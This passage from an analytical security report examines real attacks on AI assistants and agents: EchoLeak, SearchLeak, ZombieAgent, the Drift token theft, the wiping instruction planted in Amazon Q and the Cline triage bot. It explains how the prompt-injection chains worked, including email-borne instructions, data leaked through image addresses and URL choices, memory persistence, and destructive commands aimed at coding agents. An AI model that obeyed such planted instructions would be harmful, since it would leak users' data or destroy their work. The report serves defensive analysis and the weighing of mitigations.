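Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an earlier attack on Copilot that stole a user's emails and also began with a malicious email or shared document. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who writes the blog, reported the full attack to Microsoft in February 2024. On the day Aim published, Willison (2025) described EchoLeak as an extended variant of attacks already seen in other products. Aim could fairly claim that EchoLeak was new in requiring nothing unusual of the victim and in getting past several protections in a widely used product.

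Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that his team had spent about three months working out how Copilot functioned. The team reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a repair in April but found further problems in May, and Aim did not publish its findings until the repair was complete. Gruss said five months was very long for something like this, and attributed the delay partly to the time needed to find the right teams at Microsoft and explain a new kind of flaw to them. Reddy and Gujral date the final repair to May. Microsoft made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The public announcement followed on 11 June.

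Microsoft gave the flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-32711, a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (GCVE, *CVE-2025-32711*, 2025). Both rated the attack as easy to carry out and as exposing a great deal of confidential data. Microsoft's score is higher mainly because Microsoft judged that an attacker could reach beyond the vulnerable component into others.

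### Where the chain could have been cut

Every step of the attack was necessary, so blocking any one of them would in principle have stopped it, but some steps are much easier to block reliably than others. A month after EchoLeak became public, Microsoft (2025) distinguished probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to work, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails. The injection filter was probabilistic, and so is training or instructing the model to disregard commands in emails.

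The best place for a guaranteed block was the automatic request at the end of the attack. If the browser had refused to load any image whose address the model had written, the secret would have stayed on the page. Users would have lost very little, because Copilot can explain when a contract runs out without fetching a picture from the internet. Data could then have left only if the employee did something, such as clicking the link in the earlier version of the attack. A stranger's email could still have made Copilot give false answers.

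Reddy and Gujral propose a long list of fixes and use a table to match eight of them to parts of the attack. The table records what they expect, since they did not reproduce the attack or run experiments. It also supports stopping the attack at the same point. The measures they expect to prevent zero-click theft are lists of allowed addresses, a strict content security policy, a signed proxy for images, and human approval.

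Two of these were already there in some form. Copilot's page had a content security policy with a list of allowed domains, and the attack went through one of them. Reddy and Gujral advise developers to allow only the company's own domains, but the Teams service used in the attack was Microsoft's own. A stricter list helps only if someone also checks what outsiders can use each listed service to do. Their most relevant advice for EchoLeak is to restrict services that fetch outside addresses.

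The signed proxy is the stronger idea. All images pass through one service, which loads an image only if its address carries a valid signature from the application. The model can write any address but cannot produce the signature. This works as long as the application signs only addresses it has chosen itself, and fails if it signs whatever appears in the model's answer.

Human approval looks weaker than its place in the table suggests. Reddy and Gujral imagine a user deciding whether to let Copilot fetch something from a plainly suspicious domain. In EchoLeak, the request went to a Microsoft domain, and an employee would probably have approved it.

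Their other main proposal is to stop the attack early by keeping outside mail away from internal documents. They write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses emails from unknown senders to answer questions about internal projects. But their table lists the same measure as failing to prevent zero-click theft. The text seems right about the attack as Aim carried it out, since Copilot can't follow instructions in an email it never retrieves. The table may reflect an exception they allow, which lets users ask for outside material to be included. An employee who asks for a summary of the week's mail on a project would then bring the stranger's email back in alongside the internal material.

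This separation would also make Copilot less useful. Much of a company's important mail comes from outside, and a saleswoman who asks what discount to offer a customer needs Copilot to use both the customer's email and the internal price list. Reddy and Gujral accept that Copilot would lose some relevant information. They also suggest marking outside text with tags, which they call a hard separation, but this is another probabilistic defence because it depends on the model respecting the tags.

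Gruss told Goldman that a lasting fix would require redesigning AI agents. Blocking a route by which data leaves the system is a more modest fix, and it has to be repeated for every route. Microsoft's July 2025 article lists routes that include images, links, tools that can publish data, and covert channels, in which an outsider learns something just by seeing whether the system used a tool.

### ZombieAgent: the same theft through ChatGPT

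A few months later the security company Radware used a covert channel of this sort against ChatGPT. OpenAI had given ChatGPT connectors to Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, GitHub and other services. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes an attack that starts, like EchoLeak, with an email. When the user asks ChatGPT to do something with her inbox, ChatGPT reads the attacker's message along with the others and follows its instructions.

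Because ChatGPT can open web pages itself, the data left from OpenAI's servers, where no browser policy on the user's side could have stopped it. Radware had reported a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). OpenAI also restricted ChatGPT to opening web addresses exactly as it received them, so it could no longer write a secret into an address.

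The rule controlled the wording of each address but let ChatGPT choose which addresses to open. Radware gave ChatGPT a set of ready-made addresses, and the ones it opened, in order, spelled out the secret to whoever ran the server. Any choice that an outsider can observe carries some information, so repairs that restrict the form of a message tend to be incomplete. It would have been safer to prevent ChatGPT from opening addresses from an email while it had access to private data.

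Radware also made the attack persist by using ChatGPT's memory, which keeps facts about the user from one conversation to the next. OpenAI had seen the danger and barred ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used connectors, but ChatGPT could still consult its memory first and use a connector afterwards. In Radware's demonstration, the user shared a file from the attacker with ChatGPT, and instructions in the file added standing rules to the memory. From then on, ChatGPT read the attacker's email and carried out its instructions before answering any message, even in a new chat. The attacker could change the task by sending another email.

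ChatGPT's memory also allowed sabotage, not only espionage. Radware altered a stored medical history, and ChatGPT then gave misleading health advice.

To show how the attack could spread, the researchers had ChatGPT leak email addresses from the inbox, and the attacker's server then sent the same malicious message to each of them. The message could only work on people who had also connected their mailbox to ChatGPT. That would have limited the spread, but perhaps not by much inside a company where everybody used the same tools. A colleague's address can also help a spy get closer to a particular person.

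Radware first reported the flaw on 26 September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a company that handles such reports for OpenAI. Bugcrowd reproduced the attack four days later, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December, 81 days after the first report. According to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*, connectors came out of their trial phase that same month. Radware says an improved version of the attack succeeded every time, but it doesn't say how many times it tried. It reports no theft from real users.

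### SearchLeak: Copilot again

*SearchLeak*, published by the security company Varonis in June 2026, describes another way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot. The attack starts with a link rather than a retrieved email. The link leads to Copilot's real search page and contains a search query, which Copilot treated as an instruction and carried out as soon as the page opened. The victim had to click once, and phishing filters were unlikely to block the link because it led to a real Microsoft site.

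Varonis had earlier found the same weakness in Copilot Personal, the consumer version, and named that attack Reprompt. The company's researchers were surprised that the trick also worked on the business version, which was supposed to be better protected. The consequences were greater there, because business Copilot can search everything the employee has permission to open at work.

The stolen data left in much the same way as in EchoLeak. Copilot's answer contained an image with the data in its address. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned such images into harmless text, but it ran only when the answer was complete. Copilot displays its answers while it is still writing them, so the browser requested the image before the safeguard ran. The content security policy allowed the request because it went to Bing, Microsoft's search engine. The servers behind Bing's image search then fetched the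 attacker's address.

Varonis argues that each of the three weaknesses was necessary and that two of them were long-known web bugs. The third shows the limits of separating outside mail from internal documents, which would not have stopped SearchLeak because the instruction arrived as the employee's own search, not as a stranger's email. Preventing the page from loading images from addresses written by the model would have stopped both attacks.

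Microsoft arguably had a warning about this route for getting data out. Ravia's 2025 report reproduces the list of domains that Copilot's page allowed at the time, which included Bing and the Teams service's domain. It is unclear whether anyone could have misused Bing's image search in the same way in 2025, but Microsoft wrote in July of that year that it responds to such reports by looking for variants across the whole class of problem. Eleven months later, Varonis described a second Microsoft service on the list that would fetch outside addresses at an outsider's request.

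Microsoft had already fixed SearchLeak when it published its advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), on 4 June. It rated the flaw critical but scored it only 6.5. The US database scored EchoLeak 7.5, and the two scores differ only because SearchLeak requires an action by the user. One click on a trustworthy link is not much of an obstacle, so the lower score isn't very reassuring.

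Other flaws in Copilot became public in the weeks before. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) covers an injection flaw in Copilot's Business Chat, published on 7 May, that could disclose information without any action by the user. GCVE's *CVE-2026-42827* (2026) covers another disclosure flaw, published on 22 May. The brief official descriptions don't establish whether either attack began with an email.

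### How much the demonstrations prove

It is reasonable to object that researchers carried out all of these attacks. Aim, Radware and Varonis sell protection against such attacks and benefit when customers are alarmed. Ravia's report ends by recommending Aim's safeguards, and Gruss told Goldman that he would be "terrified" if he ran a company adopting AI agents. The researchers also chose conditions that suited them. Ravia doesn't give the share of questions that retrieved the malicious email, and Varonis's published example extracts only the title of one email, although Varonis lists meeting notes, salary data and acquisition plans among the things at risk. Real attackers may well prefer ordinary phishing, which is simpler and doesn't depend on what an employee asks an AI assistant.

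The objection is right about frequency, since nobody can tell from these reports how often such an attack would succeed against an ordinary company, or whether attackers would think it worth the effort.

There is evidence that the attacks would work. The researchers tested them on the products customers were using, with the vendors' protections switched on. Microsoft acknowledged and fixed both Copilot flaws, and Bugcrowd independently reproduced ZombieAgent. Stealing the subject line of a single email can be enough for fraud, because services often put login codes there. The flaws stayed open for months after the vendors learned of them, and anyone else who had found them could have used them during that time.

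Outsiders also work hard at such attacks when they get the chance. More than 800 people entered a public contest that Microsoft ran to test defences against prompt injection, and they produced over 370,000 attack prompts.

### Why a real theft would be hard to see

The finders' reports and the official advisories for these flaws record no actual espionage. Microsoft told Goldman that Aim's report had allowed it to act before customers were harmed. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the company's advisory ruled out use by attackers. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of EchoLeak when it assessed the flaw in June 2025. Microsoft also marked SearchLeak as unexploited.

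These statements carry some weight, particularly Microsoft's. The stolen data in EchoLeak would have passed through Microsoft's Teams service, so the company could have searched its records for suspicious requests, if it had kept them. It did not explain in its statement to Goldman how it had checked. Reddy and Gujral conclude that the private report and early repair "prevented harm", which is probably true but claims slightly more than the evidence supports. CISA's entry is even weaker evidence, because it dates from the week the flaw became public and an absence of reports means little if victims can't tell that anything happened.

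A victim would have had very little evidence of the theft. The thief does not log in, install a program or remove a file. Copilot uses the employee's account to open documents she is entitled to see, as it does all day. The email that caused the theft may have arrived a week earlier and contains no attachment or virus for a scanner to find. In SearchLeak, she might have seen Copilot searching for something she hadn't asked about, but the data had already been stolen by the time the answer was complete.

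The company's security staff would also have had trouble noticing the theft. In both Copilot attacks, the employee's browser contacted only Microsoft, which it does constantly, and the request to the attacker came from Microsoft's servers. The ZombieAgent theft took place entirely on OpenAI's systems, and Radware warned, according to SecurityBrief UK, that a company's own monitoring and logging tools may not register it. To reconstruct such a theft, an investigator would need to know which texts the assistant had retrieved for a given answer and which outside addresses the provider's servers contacted immediately afterwards. The provider holds the record of those addresses, and the victim would first need a reason to ask for it.

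## The Drift chatbot, August 2025: data theft with stolen access tokens

In August 2025, thieves copied customer records from the databases of companies that used Drift, an AI chatbot for sales. They stole the access tokens that its maker, Salesloft, held for its customers, and used them to query the customers' databases directly, so they did not need to deceive the chatbot or send it any messages. Researchers had only demonstrated the Copilot and ChatGPT attacks, but this was an actual theft, and more than 700 organisations may have lost data.

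### Why a sales chatbot held lasting tokens

Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to visitors and, according to Krebs on Security (2025), to turn these conversations into sales leads in Salesforce, the database where many companies keep track of their customers. Cloudflare, which runs a network that carries and protects other companies' web traffic, had Drift on its site so that any visitor could contact it.

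Visitors write to the chatbot at all hours, often when nobody from the company is there to log in to Salesforce for it. An administrator therefore approves the connection once, and Drift keeps the resulting tokens. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the stolen tokens included refresh tokens, which keep such a connection alive. Anyone who copied a refresh token could also use it until somebody revoked it.

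Customers could also connect Drift to hundreds of other services, including Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Salesloft says it has over 5,000 customers, so a break-in there could expose systems at many other companies.

The tokens also seem to have given the chatbot more access than it needed to pass new enquiries to salespeople. Cloudflare kept its customers' support tickets, which Salesforce calls cases, in the same database, and the Drift token could read their text in bulk.

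### From GitHub to the tokens

The attackers got into Salesloft months before they accessed any customer's data. Mandiant, Google's incident-response division, investigated for Salesloft, which summarises the findings on its *Trust Center*, a page of security notices. The intrusion began on 22 March 2025. Between March and June the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where the company stored and developed its software. They downloaded code, added a guest user and set up automated jobs.

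Source code is useful to attackers partly because developers leave passwords and keys in it. Mandiant reported that the attackers had looked for such secrets and taken some from the software's settings. The clean-up included replacing secrets found in the code. The attackers then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud, and took the customers' tokens.

The Hacker News noted in September that nobody knew how the attackers had got into the GitHub account, and Salesloft's summary of the finished investigation doesn't explain it either. Salesloft does mention that they used personal access tokens, which let a developer's software log in to GitHub without a password, so this part of the attack may also have depended on stolen tokens. The company also doesn't say how they moved from GitHub to AWS, but the obvious guess is that they found a key left in the code or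 settings.

### Nine days at Cloudflare

According to Google's public warning, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the thefts from Salesforce began on 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The attackers exported large volumes of records on customers, users, sales and support cases. Cloudflare (2025) published the most detailed timeline of what they did inside one company.

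On 9 August, someone used a program that searches for leaked secrets to test a key belonging to one of Cloudflare's customers, but the key no longer worked. The attackers had not yet entered Cloudflare's Salesforce database, so they must have found the key elsewhere. Cloudflare suggests that it may have come from another Drift customer.

The attackers first logged in to the database late on 12 August and listed the types of record it held. The next day they looked at how support cases were structured and ran a first broad query on them. On 14 August they spent hours counting accounts and users, studying how staff handled cases, and checking Salesforce's request limits. Cloudflare thinks they wanted to stay under those limits to avoid detection. After almost two days of inactivity, they came back on 16 August and counted the cases.

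The main theft came on 17 August, when the attackers logged in from a different server and started a bulk export, a standard Salesforce feature for moving large amounts of data. In just over three minutes they had copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases, but not the attached files. They deleted the export job 24 seconds after it finished.

Nobody has established how many other companies were similarly affected. Google put the number of potentially affected organisations at more than 700, while The Hacker News counted 22 companies that had confirmed an impact by early September. Salesforce said "a small number of customers" were affected, according to BeyondMachines. The extortion group ShinyHunters claimed to have stolen 1.5 billion records from 760 companies, or about two million per company (Dissent, 2025, *ShinyHunters claims 1.5 billion Salesforce records stolen in Drift hacks*).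 Nobody outside the group has verified this claim.

### Passwords in support tickets

Larsen and colleagues judged that the thieves mainly wanted credentials, though names and phone numbers of business contacts also have some value to criminals. After each export, the thieves searched the data for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, which companies use to store and analyse large amounts of data.

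Attackers can find working keys in support cases. A customer whose software won't connect may ask the supplier for help and paste in a log or configuration file that contains one. Cloudflare says it never asks customers to send secrets this way, but some did. Its staff searched the stolen text and found 104 keys for Cloudflare's own services. They replaced all of them and saw no sign of misuse.

One theft can lead to others. A stolen Drift token gives access to a supplier's Salesforce database, a support case there may contain a key to a customer's cloud account, and that account may hold keys to further systems. The failed test of 9 August looks like an attempt at such lateral movement. Revoking the Drift tokens blocks only the first of these steps. Cory Michal of the security company AppOmni told IT Brew (*Forgot about Salesforce data theft?*, 2026) that the thieves appear to have taken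 further keys that work until each customer replaces them.

In January 2026, the food-delivery company Grubhub confirmed a breach and extortion demands. IT Brew, relying on reporting by BleepingComputer, connects that attack to data from the Drift thefts five months earlier.

### Why the queries looked legitimate

The attackers sent Salesforce valid tokens from an application that customers had approved, and requested data that the application was allowed to read. Two-factor authentication, which seems to have protected many Instagram accounts, did not stop them because it applies at login, and an administrator had logged in long before. The FBI's *Cyber Criminal Groups UNC6040 and UNC6395 Compromising Salesforce Instances for Data Theft* (2025) makes the same point about a different campaign, in which callers persuaded employees to approve a malicious application. Salesforce issues the tokens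 itself, so the activity can look like that of a trusted integration, which Drift actually was.

Salesloft told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of internet addresses. The thieves instead connected from rented servers and through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, and one of their programs identified itself to Salesforce as a "multi-org fetcher". Comparing addresses could have exposed the thieves at their first login. Apparently nobody did so in time, and Salesloft doesn't say what led to the discovery.

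The thieves deleted the export jobs, which removed the most direct evidence but left the underlying logs. Google's researchers advised victims to search those logs for the Drift user's activity and to ask Salesforce for the exact queries. Victims had considerably more evidence than a Copilot user would have had after an EchoLeak attack, because the thieves had to log in and Salesforce recorded the logins.

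A log of queries doesn't necessarily show what the queries returned. Avalara's *Updated information regarding a security update for Salesloft Drift* says that, according to Salesforce, its systems could not recreate the exact search results the thief saw. A victim can run the same query again, but the records may have changed since. Cloudflare could more easily work out what was taken, because the thieves had copied the text of its cases wholesale and it could search its own copy.

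### What the victims disclosed

Cloudflare learned of the theft from Salesforce and Salesloft on 23 August, six days after the bulk export. It told all affected customers on 2 September and advised them to treat anything they had shared through its support system as compromised. It also accepted responsibility for its choice of tools. The Record's *Cloudflare, Zscaler among companies impacted by Salesloft Drift incident* reports that the security companies Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks published their own accounts the same day.

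Avalara, a tax-software company, identified the problem on 27 August, the day after Google's warning. Its statement is much shorter and more reassuring than Cloudflare's. The thief's searches gave access to contact details, case information, sales data and billing items, but not to attached files. Avalara was still searching its cases for customers' credentials and had found none. It left customers to decide whether to replace any credentials they might have sent, while Cloudflare urged its customers to replace theirs. Avalara's advice is reasonable if its search was thorough, but the company doesn't describe the search, whereas Cloudflare explains that it wrote its own tools to detect keys by their pattern and randomness.

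The software company Elastic never received a notification, but says it investigated anyway because it used Drift. Elastic reported that its Salesforce database was untouched, but that one mailbox was exposed through Drift Email, a separate connection that lets Drift work with a company's mail.

A fourth company, Sophos (2025), used Drift but had never connected it directly to Salesforce, so Drift held no token that the thieves could use there. Its Secureworks business had removed Drift and all its connections in April, months before the thefts from Salesforce, although the attackers were already inside Salesloft's GitHub account by then.

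### What each delay cost

The longest and most damaging delay was the time Salesloft took to notice the intrusion, about five months, which Security Affairs' *Hackers breached Salesloft's GitHub in March, and used stole tokens* rounds up to six. If Salesloft had found the attackers in its GitHub account by June, it could probably have kept them from getting the tokens. Revoking the tokens on 16 August would still have prevented the bulk export of Cloudflare's data, though not the loss of data from the first broad query.

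On 20 August Salesloft announced that it had "detected a security issue" and had revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce, which ended the thieves' access to Salesforce through Drift. As Krebs on Security pointed out, Salesloft didn't mention stolen tokens in the notice. It only asked administrators to reconnect, "out of an abundance of caution". The notice gave them no reason to search old logs or replace passwords in support cases. Elastic dates Salesloft's public disclosure to 26 August, which suggests that the first notice drew little attention.

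Customers who reconnected Drift as instructed may also have given new tokens to a system that the attackers could still reach. Mandiant's timeline of the intrusion runs until 5 September, the day Salesloft took Drift offline. Salesforce limited that risk by disabling the Drift connection on 27 August, according to its *Security Advisories*, and there is no public evidence that the attackers used any of the new tokens.

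On 26 August, Google told victims what the thieves were after and how to look for them. The known exports had ended by then, so the six days between Salesloft's notice and Google's warning probably led to little further theft of Salesforce data. But the thieves had six more days to use any keys they had found in the stolen data before most of the owners knew they needed to replace them.

The most clearly avoidable mistake was telling customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce that they were unaffected. Salesloft said this in its notice, and Google at first repeated it in its own warning. On 28 August, Google reported that the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift Email and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google revoked those tokens and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. The email tokens had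 stayed valid for eight days after the first alarm, although Google reports no misuse in that time.

Salesloft could cancel only the OAuth tokens it managed centrally. Some customers had connected Drift to other services with their own keys and had to revoke those themselves. Salesforce cut off all of Salesloft's products, including ones with no sign of compromise, so customers temporarily lost the automatic exchange of data between Salesforce and Salesloft. Drift came back online on 16 September, but as of February 2026 Salesforce still refused to let it connect.

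### Who UNC6395 was

The theft counts as espionage whoever was behind it. The evidence suggests the thieves worked for money rather than for a government, but this is less certain.

Google calls the attackers UNC6395, where "UNC" stands for an uncategorised group, and Cloudflare calls them GRUB1. Members of a Telegram channel named Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters, which combines the names of three criminal groups including ShinyHunters, soon claimed responsibility. Austin Larsen, one of the researchers behind Google's warning, told Krebs on Security that there was no compelling evidence for the claim, and that the channel's most active members seemed to know only what was already public.

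In September, ShinyHunters said they had found the Drift tokens by searching Salesloft's code with TruffleHog, a program that finds exposed credentials, according to TechRadar. Much of this account was already public, since Cloudflare had named TruffleHog on 2 September and Salesloft had disclosed the GitHub intrusion a few days later. The claim also fits poorly with Mandiant's finding that the tokens came from Drift's cloud environment, unless the code contained credentials for that environment rather than the tokens themselves.

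Press coverage often confused this theft with an earlier one. In the earlier campaign, which Google tracks as UNC6040 and attributes to ShinyHunters, callers tricked employees into giving them access to Salesforce. Google itself lost data this way. Security Affairs lists Google among the Drift victims, but Google says it was never a Drift customer. The FBI treats the two groups as separate and calls both criminal. Its alert links both to extortion in general terms but describes ransom demands only for UNC6040.

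Extortion threats against the Drift victims followed. Krebs on Security reported in October that Scattered LAPSUS$ Hunters planned to extort hundreds of companies that had lost data through Salesloft, and that Salesforce refused to pay. BleepingComputer's sources named ShinyHunters as the group behind the Grubhub demands. The extortionists may not be the thieves, because criminals also buy and share data, but possessing stolen data is better evidence of responsibility for the theft than a boast on Telegram. Michal thinks the groups may overlap.

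In September 2025, Cloudflare called the attackers "advanced". In a presentation from winter 2026, it describes an actor based in Russia, with an unknown but possibly financial motive, and rates it "unsophisticated" but highly effective. "Unsophisticated" fits the known facts better, because the attackers used ordinary Salesforce functions and a public tool for finding secrets, and needed no flaw in Salesforce itself. The search for credentials would suit a spy agency as well as a criminal gang, and a Russian location doesn't show which was responsible.

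### Whether the AI was incidental

The theft worked as an ordinary supply-chain breach does, by reaching many companies through a supplier they shared. As with Instagram's support tool, a plain web form with the same access would have been just as exposed.

A similar breach in June 2026 supports the sceptic. Help Net Security's *Klue breach lead to Salesforce data theft, Huntress affected* (2026) describes an attack on Klue, a market-intelligence platform. The attackers got in with a long-unused credential from an abandoned prototype and changed Klue's software to collect customers' tokens. They used the tokens to take sales data from customers including the security company Huntress, then demanded contact within 48 hours. Klue alerted its customers two days after the break-in, far sooner than Salesloft had, but the attackers had already taken the data. The article doesn't mention an AI system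 at Klue.

Generative AI may have helped the Drift thieves. Cloudflare claims that GRUB1 used it to find its way around companies' platforms in real time (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That might explain how an unsophisticated group managed so much, but attackers could use AI this way against any kind of software.

The breach still matters for the security of AI agents because agents need the same kind of lasting access, often to mail and files as well as customer records. An agent's stored credentials become more valuable to a thief as the agent becomes more useful. In the same weeks, Salesforce was protecting its own AI agents against prompt injection by requiring a person to confirm actions such as password resets. That is a sensible precaution against manipulation, but thieves with a stolen token bypass it by sending their requests straight to the database.

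## Amazon's coding assistant, July 2025: attempted sabotage through planted instructions

In July 2025, an attacker planted an instruction in Amazon's AI coding assistant to erase the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon sent the instruction out to customers in an official update. An error in the planted code stopped it from working, and Amazon says it changed nothing on customers' systems. Unlike the Drift thieves, who wanted data they could use, this attacker apparently wanted to destroy other people's work.

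### What a coding assistant can reach

An AI coding assistant is an agent that reads a project's code, changes it, and runs commands to test the result. It often runs on the developer's machine under the developer's account, so it can delete any file the developer can. Many developers also keep cloud credentials on that machine, and an assistant could use them to shut down servers or erase databases.

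Unlike an assistant that answers questions about contracts, a coding assistant can hardly work without permission to delete files, because programmers routinely delete and overwrite them.

Other coding agents work inside pipelines, the automated systems that build software from source code, test it and publish it. An agent in a pipeline may set off steps that run with stronger credentials than its own, as in the earlier example of an agent that starts a company's release process. Any damage it does can also outlast its session, for example if it alters a configuration file that the live product uses. A saboteur who controls a pipeline can reach everyone who installs the software it publishes.

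### How the instruction got into the product

The Amazon Q Developer extension adds Amazon's assistant to Visual Studio Code (VS Code), a popular program for writing software. Amazon develops the extension in public on GitHub, where outsiders can propose changes to the code through "pull requests".

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a bulletin on the flaw CVE-2025-8217, the attacker got in with an access token. AWS's automated build service, CodeBuild, held the token so that it could work with the code on GitHub. According to a second AWS bulletin (2025), CodeBuild could build a proposed change automatically, which meant running a stranger's code on a machine that had the token in its memory. The attacker used this to steal the token for two AWS projects, one of which contained the Q extension.

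The token gave write as well as read access to the project, which AWS calls inappropriate scoping. The attacker could therefore add code directly, and the release process included it automatically. On AWS's account, the attacker needed no reviewer's approval. The Stack's *Five questions for AWS after a troubling supply chain breach* quotes Corey Quinn, a commentator on AWS, summing up the incident as a pull request that "got merged", which instead suggests a careless reviewer.

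Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* pieces together the next steps from public GitHub records. On the morning of Sunday 13 July, an account posted an abusive complaint about the assistant. About twelve hours later, the same account put the destructive instruction into a backup file that another contributor had added less than an hour before. It then changed the packaging script to fetch this file only when building a release version, which kept the planted code out of tests. The change had the same description as another contributor's harmless change.

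Amazon released the result as version 1.84.0 on 17 July. It removed the change to the script late on 18 July and released version 1.85.0 early the next morning, about 31 hours after version 1.84.0.

The public record does not show the theft of the token. The hacker claimed to have received administrator credentials after a pull request in late June, but Zenity Labs found no activity by the hacker's account in the project that month. The hacker may have used another account or removed the traces. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told The Stack that nobody outside had seen the pull request that extracted the token.

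### What it asked for, and why it failed

When a developer opened VS Code, the extension was supposed to start a separate command-line version of Q, give it the planted text, and let it use all its tools without asking for confirmation. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* printed the beginning of the text, which told the assistant to return the machine to a near-factory state and delete files and cloud resources.

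The attacker could have planted ordinary destructive code, but instead planted instructions that left an AI agent to work out what each machine contained and which cloud resources it could reach. Instructions in English may also get past scanners that look for malicious code. But the method was less reliable than ordinary code, because the model might have refused, and a developer who had never installed the command-line version would presumably have been safe. The method suited the attacker's stated purpose of exposing Amazon's AI "security theater".

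AWS says the malicious code "was unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error". *CodeBreach*, by the cloud-security company Wiz, says it ran on users' machines but failed because of a typo. The catalogue entry reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) reconciles the two accounts. The planted code ran on customers' computers when the extension started, but the error made its call to the assistant fail, so the AI never received the instruction. The entry rates the flaw's severity as medium, at 5.1 out of 10, which would be hard to defend if the call had worked.

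Quinn objected that Amazon couldn't know that nobody was harmed. The planted text instructed the assistant to record its deletions in a file on the same machine, and Amazon had no way to search its customers' machines for that file. But AWS's claim doesn't depend on such a search. If the error makes the call fail, the call should fail on every machine, and anyone with a copy of version 1.84.0 can check the code.

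Quinn's doubt applies better to whatever else the attacker did with the token. Bargury asked AWS which other projects the token could reach and whether AWS had silently repaired other tampering. In its bulletins, AWS names two projects but does not answer the rest of his questions.

Public evidence doesn't settle whether the error was intentional. The Stack calls it "likely intentional", and the hacker told 404 Media that they could have done much more damage. The care they took elsewhere makes that plausible, but someone whose attack had failed by accident would also have good reason to make the same claim.

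### How Amazon noticed, and what it told customers

AWS credits researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences with reporting the flaw in CodeBuild, and says it found while investigating their report that an attacker had already used the flaw. Quinn's newsletter, Last Week in AWS, claims instead that Amazon acted because a reporter asked questions. GitHub records show that Amazon removed the planted code almost five days before 404 Media published its story. This favours AWS's version, although the reporter could have contacted Amazon before the removal.

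AWS published its first bulletin on the evening of 23 July, about eleven hours after the story. A copy in TheNote's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) says only that someone had "attempted" a modification and that no end-users were affected. In a later wording, quoted in AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), AWS says its own forensic analysis had found the change. The version of 25 July finally states that the company distributed malicious code to customers. It also gives them advice they could have used a week earlier, which is to remove every installation of 1.84.0 because the code is still there, even though it can't work.

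AWS's repair of the build service was also incomplete. The attack prompted Wiz to examine other AWS projects in August 2025. Four of them allowed automatic builds only for approved contributors, but a mistake in the filter let Wiz's researchers pass as approved. They took over the project for AWS's JavaScript toolkit, which the company's management console uses. After the Q incident, AWS had added protection against reading tokens from memory, but it had overlooked the process whose memory Wiz read. Wiz's takeover was a demonstration, and AWS said its logs showed that nobody else had exploited the faulty filter.

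### Cline, February 2026: from a public issue to a release

Cline is an open-source AI coding assistant. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026) gives the company's account of how someone published an unauthorised version of it. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers had added a bot to sort the problem reports, called issues, that anyone can post on its GitHub page. The bot used Anthropic's model Claude and could run commands on the machine it ran on. An attacker could therefore put instructions in an issue's title and have the bot carry them out. Rizwan concedes that this amounted to giving every GitHub user command-line access.

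The developers had restricted the bot's GitHub permissions, so it could read the code but not change it. But GitHub keeps a store of reusable files, called a cache, to make builds faster, and the bot shared one with the process that published Cline's nightly test versions. Anyone who controlled the bot could replace files in the cache. The nightly process would then run those files with access to Cline's publishing tokens, which could also publish normal releases.

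The security researcher Adnan Khan found the flaw and described it in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). He reported it to Cline on 1 January 2026, followed up several times without getting a useful reply, and published it on 9 February. Cline then removed the bot within 30 minutes.

Cline then began replacing its tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, the public registry from which programmers install JavaScript software. The management page Cline used to check its work showed no active tokens. On 10 February an anonymous correspondent told Khan that they had working credentials. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had replaced everything. On 17 February someone used the npm token Cline had failed to delete to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

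That version was available for about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Rizwan calls the addition benign because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the rest of the package was unchanged. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists the release as malicious code. The malicious label is better justified, since a stranger installed an AI agent on people's machines without their consent, though no one is known to have lost data.

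The primary sources confirm the flaw in the bot and the unauthorised release, but they don't prove that the flaw led to the release. Khan got the bot to obey planted instructions in every attempt, but he tested only his own copy of the project, as he stresses in a statement reproduced by the AI Incident Database. He also found signs that someone had tampered with Cline's nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February. He considers the bot the most obvious way in but says the actual entry point is unclear. Rizwan explains what an attacker could have done through the bot and describes the misuse of the token, but doesn't show that anyone got in through the bot.

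Grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* states as fact that an unknown person found Khan's test and used it against Cline. This is probably true, but the title claims more than the public evidence supports.

### Instructions inside the product and outside it

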